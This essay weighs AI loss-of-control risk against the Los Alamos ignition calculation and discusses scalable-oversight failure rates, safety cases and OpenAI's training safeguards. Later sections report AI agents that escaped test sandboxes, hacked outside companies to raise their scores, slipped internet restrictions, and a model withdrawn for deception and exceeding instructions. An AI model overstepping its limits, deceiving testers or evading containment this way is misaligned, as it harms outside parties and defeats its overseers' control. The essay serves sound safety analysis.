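In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

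His colleague Alex Zhao thought American companies could probably agree among themselves to slow down, and he worried more about an arms race with China. In a comment preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the signatures and comments, he wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran its test anyway. He feared that countries under the same pressure would deploy AI without proper safeguards, and that humanity might lose key infrastructure or its power over its own future.

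Zhao got some of the history wrong. The physicists worried about nitrogen, and LA-602, the Los Alamos report on ignition, excluded oxygen as too stable. In August a writer on an online forum objected to the rest of Zhao's version too, saying that Edward Teller raised the alarm, his colleagues worked on the problem until they were reasonably certain that the risk was zero, and then the project continued.

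That correction goes too far in the opposite direction. The calculation the writer explains in detail dates from 1946, a year after the test. Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer had kept the project going while others were still studying the danger. That decision supports Zhao's argument better than the test does, and it adds a point he left out, that the German rival they feared was hardly racing.

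The same disagreement came up in 2024 in a discussion of "Principles for the AGI Race", an essay by former OpenAI researcher William Saunders. One commenter argued that the ignition calculations were good but still open to reasonable doubt, because Fermi and others kept rechecking them until the day of the test. Rechecking is weak evidence of doubt, since careful people also recheck things they believe. The last sentence of LA-602 is better evidence for the commenter's view, because it calls for further work. People often leave that sentence out when they quote the report as final.

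LA-602 exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty, and the writer who corrected Zhao also thought AI developers should do the same. They would need a calculation of their own to do so.

### Tegmark's demand

In May 2025 Max Tegmark called on every company trying to build superintelligent AI to calculate the Compton constant, his name for the probability that humans lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which followed up a report in The Guardian. He also wanted the companies to agree on a common method, which he thought would create political pressure to adopt safety measures.

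Tegmark's own figure was about 90%. PC Gamer presented it as the result of a calculation like Compton's and mentioned a paper he had written with three students. That paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), estimated how often weaker, trusted AIs would successfully supervise a stronger AI that is trying to defeat them. If the stronger AI is 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating of general ability, the estimated success rate is between 9.4% and 51.7%, depending on the task.

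They call the story about Compton apocryphal and give his limit as 3 × 10^−5, which is ten times too high, while PC Gamer repeats the mistaken figure of one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of 90. This doesn't affect the argument about AI, but it suggests that few people have used the original number.

### Does 90% follow from the paper?

The paper's success rates imply that supervision fails between 48% and 91% of the time. On two of the four tasks it fails about 90% of the time, so Tegmark's figure matches the pessimistic end of the range. But Engels and colleagues do not present any of these rates as the Compton constant. They write that their method could estimate it once it is applied to more realistic settings. The 90% figure is therefore Tegmark's own judgement, and the paper supports it only loosely.

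The figure also depends heavily on the gap of 400 points. In the rating system, which comes from chess, a player who is D points behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The formula gives these results if each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at both supervising and escaping supervision, and if an AI supervising an equally able AI has a 50% chance of success.

| Gap in ability | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
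|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 36% | 64% |
| 200 points | 24% | 76% |
| 400 points | 9% | 91% |
| 800 points | 1% | 99% |

In this simple case, choosing 400 points implies a failure rate of about 90% without any experiment. The experiments are useful because they show how far real tasks depart from the simple case, sometimes in the supervisor's favour. But nobody knows how far ahead of its supervisors a superintelligent AI would be, so nobody can say which row applies.

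The result also depends on how people arrange the supervision. Engels and colleagues studied chains in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every link has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In the simple case, two links with gaps of 200 points each succeed only 24% × 24%, or 6%, of the time, which is worse than a single link with a gap of 400. If the task favours the supervisor by 400 points at equal ability, however, the single link succeeds 50% of the time and the two links 58%. "Constant" is therefore a misleading name, because the chance of losing control of an AI depends on how its developers build and supervise it, whereas no decision about supervision at Los Alamos affected the chance that nitrogen would ignite.

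The failure rates also apply only to an AI that tries to defeat its supervisors, because the researchers instructed the stronger models to do so. If there were a 30% chance that a superintelligent AI would try, and a 90% chance that it would then succeed, the risk would be 27%. The risk could also be lower because a company would have other safeguards and a single failure of supervision need not be permanent. But it could be higher than 90%, since the gap might be far larger than 400 points and a failure in one link might make failure in the next more likely.

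Tegmark's request is still reasonable. Engels and colleagues point out that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the risk negligible, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put it at 10% to 20%, and that others think loss of control is the default outcome. A calculation would help people who disagree this much, even if it only showed which assumption they disagree about.

### How far this is from LA-602

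The ignition calculation used physical laws that hold well outside the range where physicists have tested them. Energy is conserved at 100 billion degrees as it is at room temperature, so Emil Konopinski and his co-authors could reason about air hotter than anyone had made. Engels and colleagues had to fit lines to the performance of existing models, and the slope of such trends can change. They expect an AI's skill at a task to stay flat until the AI is able enough to attempt the task, then rise, then level off when it can do no better. They have no data on superintelligent AI, and no known law from which to work out where on that curve it would be.

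LA-602 could also use worst-case inputs because the size of a nucleus limited how bad they could be. An AI researcher can assume the worst about an AI's motives, as the paper in effect does, but the AI's ability has no obvious limit. If the researcher assumes the largest imaginable gap between the AI's ability and its supervisor's, supervision always fails, so a worst-case calculation offers no reassurance.

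Physics does limit AI in some ways. A given set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, but this offers little reassurance because nobody knows how few operations an AI would need to get out of control. A more useful limit is that an AI on a computer with no outside connection can't send messages over the internet. This limit holds only while people keep the computer isolated, though, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a locked testing environment.

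Unlike the wartime physicists, who worked in secret, Engels and colleagues published their method, so others can criticise it or repeat the experiments. But a team that repeated them would still rely on the same assumptions. The ignition result became more convincing when physicists at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. There is no equivalent measurement of how an AI will behave when it has the chance to do serious harm, and an AI, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently when it is being tested. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, another signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters", according to akrolsmir.

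### Proofs about a modelled world

Some researchers hope to get closer to the certainty of physics by changing how people build AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and others proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will lead only to those outcomes. If the outcomes are uncertain, the proof might instead show that the chance of an unacceptable one is below some limit.

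Suppose, for example, that an AI controls a pump filling a water tank. The pump adds at most 2 litres a second and takes at most 3 seconds to stop. If a safety rule always stops the pump while there is still room for more than 6 litres, the tank cannot overflow, and nobody has to know how the AI thinks to prove this. Like the energy balance in LA-602, the proof bounds the worst case. But it covers only the model of the tank and pump. If the real pump sticks, or someone empties a bucket into the tank, the water can overflow even though the proof is correct.

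The approach suits power grids, medical devices and other systems that engineers can describe precisely. A general-purpose AI that writes software and talks to people is much harder to cover, because the model has to include those people and every computer the AI might reach. "Harm" is also difficult to define precisely enough for a proof. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme to develop the idea, but the leading companies are still working towards something weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI said that even a well-organised written argument for safety was a goal it had not yet reached.

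### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio and several colleagues have also worked on a method in which an AI would consider many theories that fit the evidence, so it would not need one agreed model of the world. Before each action, the AI would estimate the probability of harm under the more dangerous theories. If that probability is too high, a separate safeguard would block the action.

Take an invented case with three theories about what an action will do.

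| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 0.6% chance of harm, nearly all of it from theory C. A more cautious rule uses the highest chance of harm among the theories that are still plausible. If theories with a probability of at least 1% count as plausible, the bound is 50% and the safeguard blocks the action. If the cut-off is 5%, theory C is excluded and the bound is 1%.

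This resembles how LA-602 assumed the most dangerous physically credible rate of fusion. But the physicists could work out that rate easily, whereas a safeguard for AI would have to search through an enormous number of theories and estimate how likely each one was. The method also works only if the true theory is among those it considers. It would have missed the lithium-7 reaction that made the Castle Bravo bomb so powerful unless someone had included a theory in which lithium-7 mattered.

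A bound of this kind would apply to each action separately while the AI was running, so a company would not have to predict everything the AI might do. But an AI that takes a million actions, each with an independent one in a million chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

### Safety cases

AI companies have been moving towards safety cases, which other industries already use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A safety case can contain calculations, test results and expert judgement. A safety case for Trinity could have included LA-602, but it would also have had to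 cover fallout and blast.

Other dangerous industries have numerical safety targets. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets its target because they know how its parts fail and can combine long records of how often pumps and valves break. AI developers have no comparable records for a new model, which may behave differently from the last one.

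Developers could still try to combine estimates for separate safeguards. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of attempting something harmful, a 5% chance of getting past its containment if it tries, and a 10% chance of then escaping notice. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But an AI able enough to break out is probably also good at avoiding notice. If containment and monitoring each fail half the time against such a model, the risk is 2.5%, 50 times higher. Developers would have to know how their safeguards fail together, which testing each one separately would not show.

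On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

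The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Someone else looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company has to start a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

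This procedure allows for model error, the possibility that a convincing argument may be wrong. The dissent report gives someone the job that Percy Bridgman took on himself when he wrote to Hans Bethe in 1946. But the people with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model, so they are not the disinterested outsiders Adrian Kent asked for in the collider debate. OpenAI's plan gives auditors enough access to check the argument but, according to Bu, no power to stop a training run.

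The proposal includes some measures to prevent a model from misleading its developers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training cannot go ahead. The automated systems that score a model's work should also not see its written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

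By November 18, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. This closes part of the gap that the September guidelines left, at least at OpenAI.

### A measure for setting the limits

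At the end of November or the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

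One proposal was to base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if that improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Developers can measure perplexity precisely, and it tends to fall steadily as models get larger, so it might seem like the kind of instrument Fermi had.

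Fermi's instruments were useful because he knew what their readings would be at the threshold. Nobody knows at what perplexity an AI becomes able to escape supervision. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI has published the figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

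The proposed test for the first limit is more closely related to safety. Companies would have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing. OpenAI has found that this monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A company might be able to pass the test without calculating the overall probability of disaster, but passing would only be evidence that it could notice a problem, not that it could fix one.

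### What counts as a first test

The Trinity test was scheduled for a specific date and time, and the physicists knew that any calculation had to be finished before then. AI developers test each model many times, at rising levels of ability, and no single test is obviously the equivalent of Trinity. Release is a natural candidate, but a model can do harm before then if it has tools or gains access to the internet. This is why OpenAI's September proposal applies during training.

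The test that matters for the first-try premise is the first time an AI is able to do something irreversible. That might happen during a training run, in an internal trial or months after release, and developers may not recognise it. They would therefore have to make a convincing case for every system that might be the first, rather than do one careful calculation the night before, and some of that effort would go into systems that were never dangerous.

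The risk also accumulates over repeated tests. If each new system brings the same risk p of a permanent loss of control, Engels and colleagues give the chance that people are still in control after n systems as (1 − p)^n. The table shows how long that chance takes to fall to one half if developers introduce six systems a year.

| Risk from each system | Systems until the chance of control is one half | Years |
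|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 69 | 11.5 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 115 |
| 3 in a million (Compton's reported limit) | 231,000 | 39,000 |

A 1% risk might look acceptable to a company considering one model, but accepting it for every model would probably lead to a failure within a few decades. Under these assumptions, slowing down helps even if nobody learns anything from the extra time, because there are fewer chances to fail each year.

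The risk would change from one system to the next, since later systems will be more capable and developers may have better safeguards. Suppose that four successive systems carry risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The total risk is about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the last system. The first three would very likely succeed however risky the fourth was, so their success gives almost no warning about it. Developers would learn more by measuring how close each system came to escaping control, just as Fermi learned more from his neutron counts than from the fact that the pile had not yet gone critical.

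### When the test is the hazard

Some evaluations meant to measure the dangers of AI have reached real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents taking a cybersecurity test had reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher, Axios reported. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency.

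Supporters of the iterative approach can cite OpenAI's subsequent actions. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run and trained at a smaller scale first to check its safeguards. It extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity, and told staff to pause anything that triggered a serious alert unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It has since concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more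 likely to exceed its instructions.

The same events can also support the first-try premise. To find out whether an AI can break into computers, testers need an AI that may be able to, and they have to rely on containment that it might defeat. The July tests caused the harm that they were supposed to help prevent. With a more capable AI, an escape during a test might be impossible to undo. The test would then be like Trinity as Teller first feared it, where the only experiment that could settle the question might also cause the disaster. OpenAI's corrections did not fully work either. In September, after OpenAI had spent weeks working on its defences, an agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

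The second escape did much less damage than the first, so the corrections may have helped. But people could survive and investigate both failures, as trial and error requires. The escapes show that developers can learn from mistakes of this size, and also that they can be wrong about whether a test is sealed. The second point matters more for a safety case, because any argument that relies on containment has to allow for the chance that containment fails.

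Smaller tests may reduce the danger. The physicists at Oak Ridge could measure nitrogen fusion safely because they needed only a thin beam of nuclei, and two nuclei collide in the same way in a laboratory as in a burning atmosphere. OpenAI's smaller training runs have a similar purpose, but they are a reliable guide only if larger models behave like smaller ones. The "emergent complexity" that OpenAI cites as an obstacle to rigorous safety cases is a reason to doubt that larger models always will.
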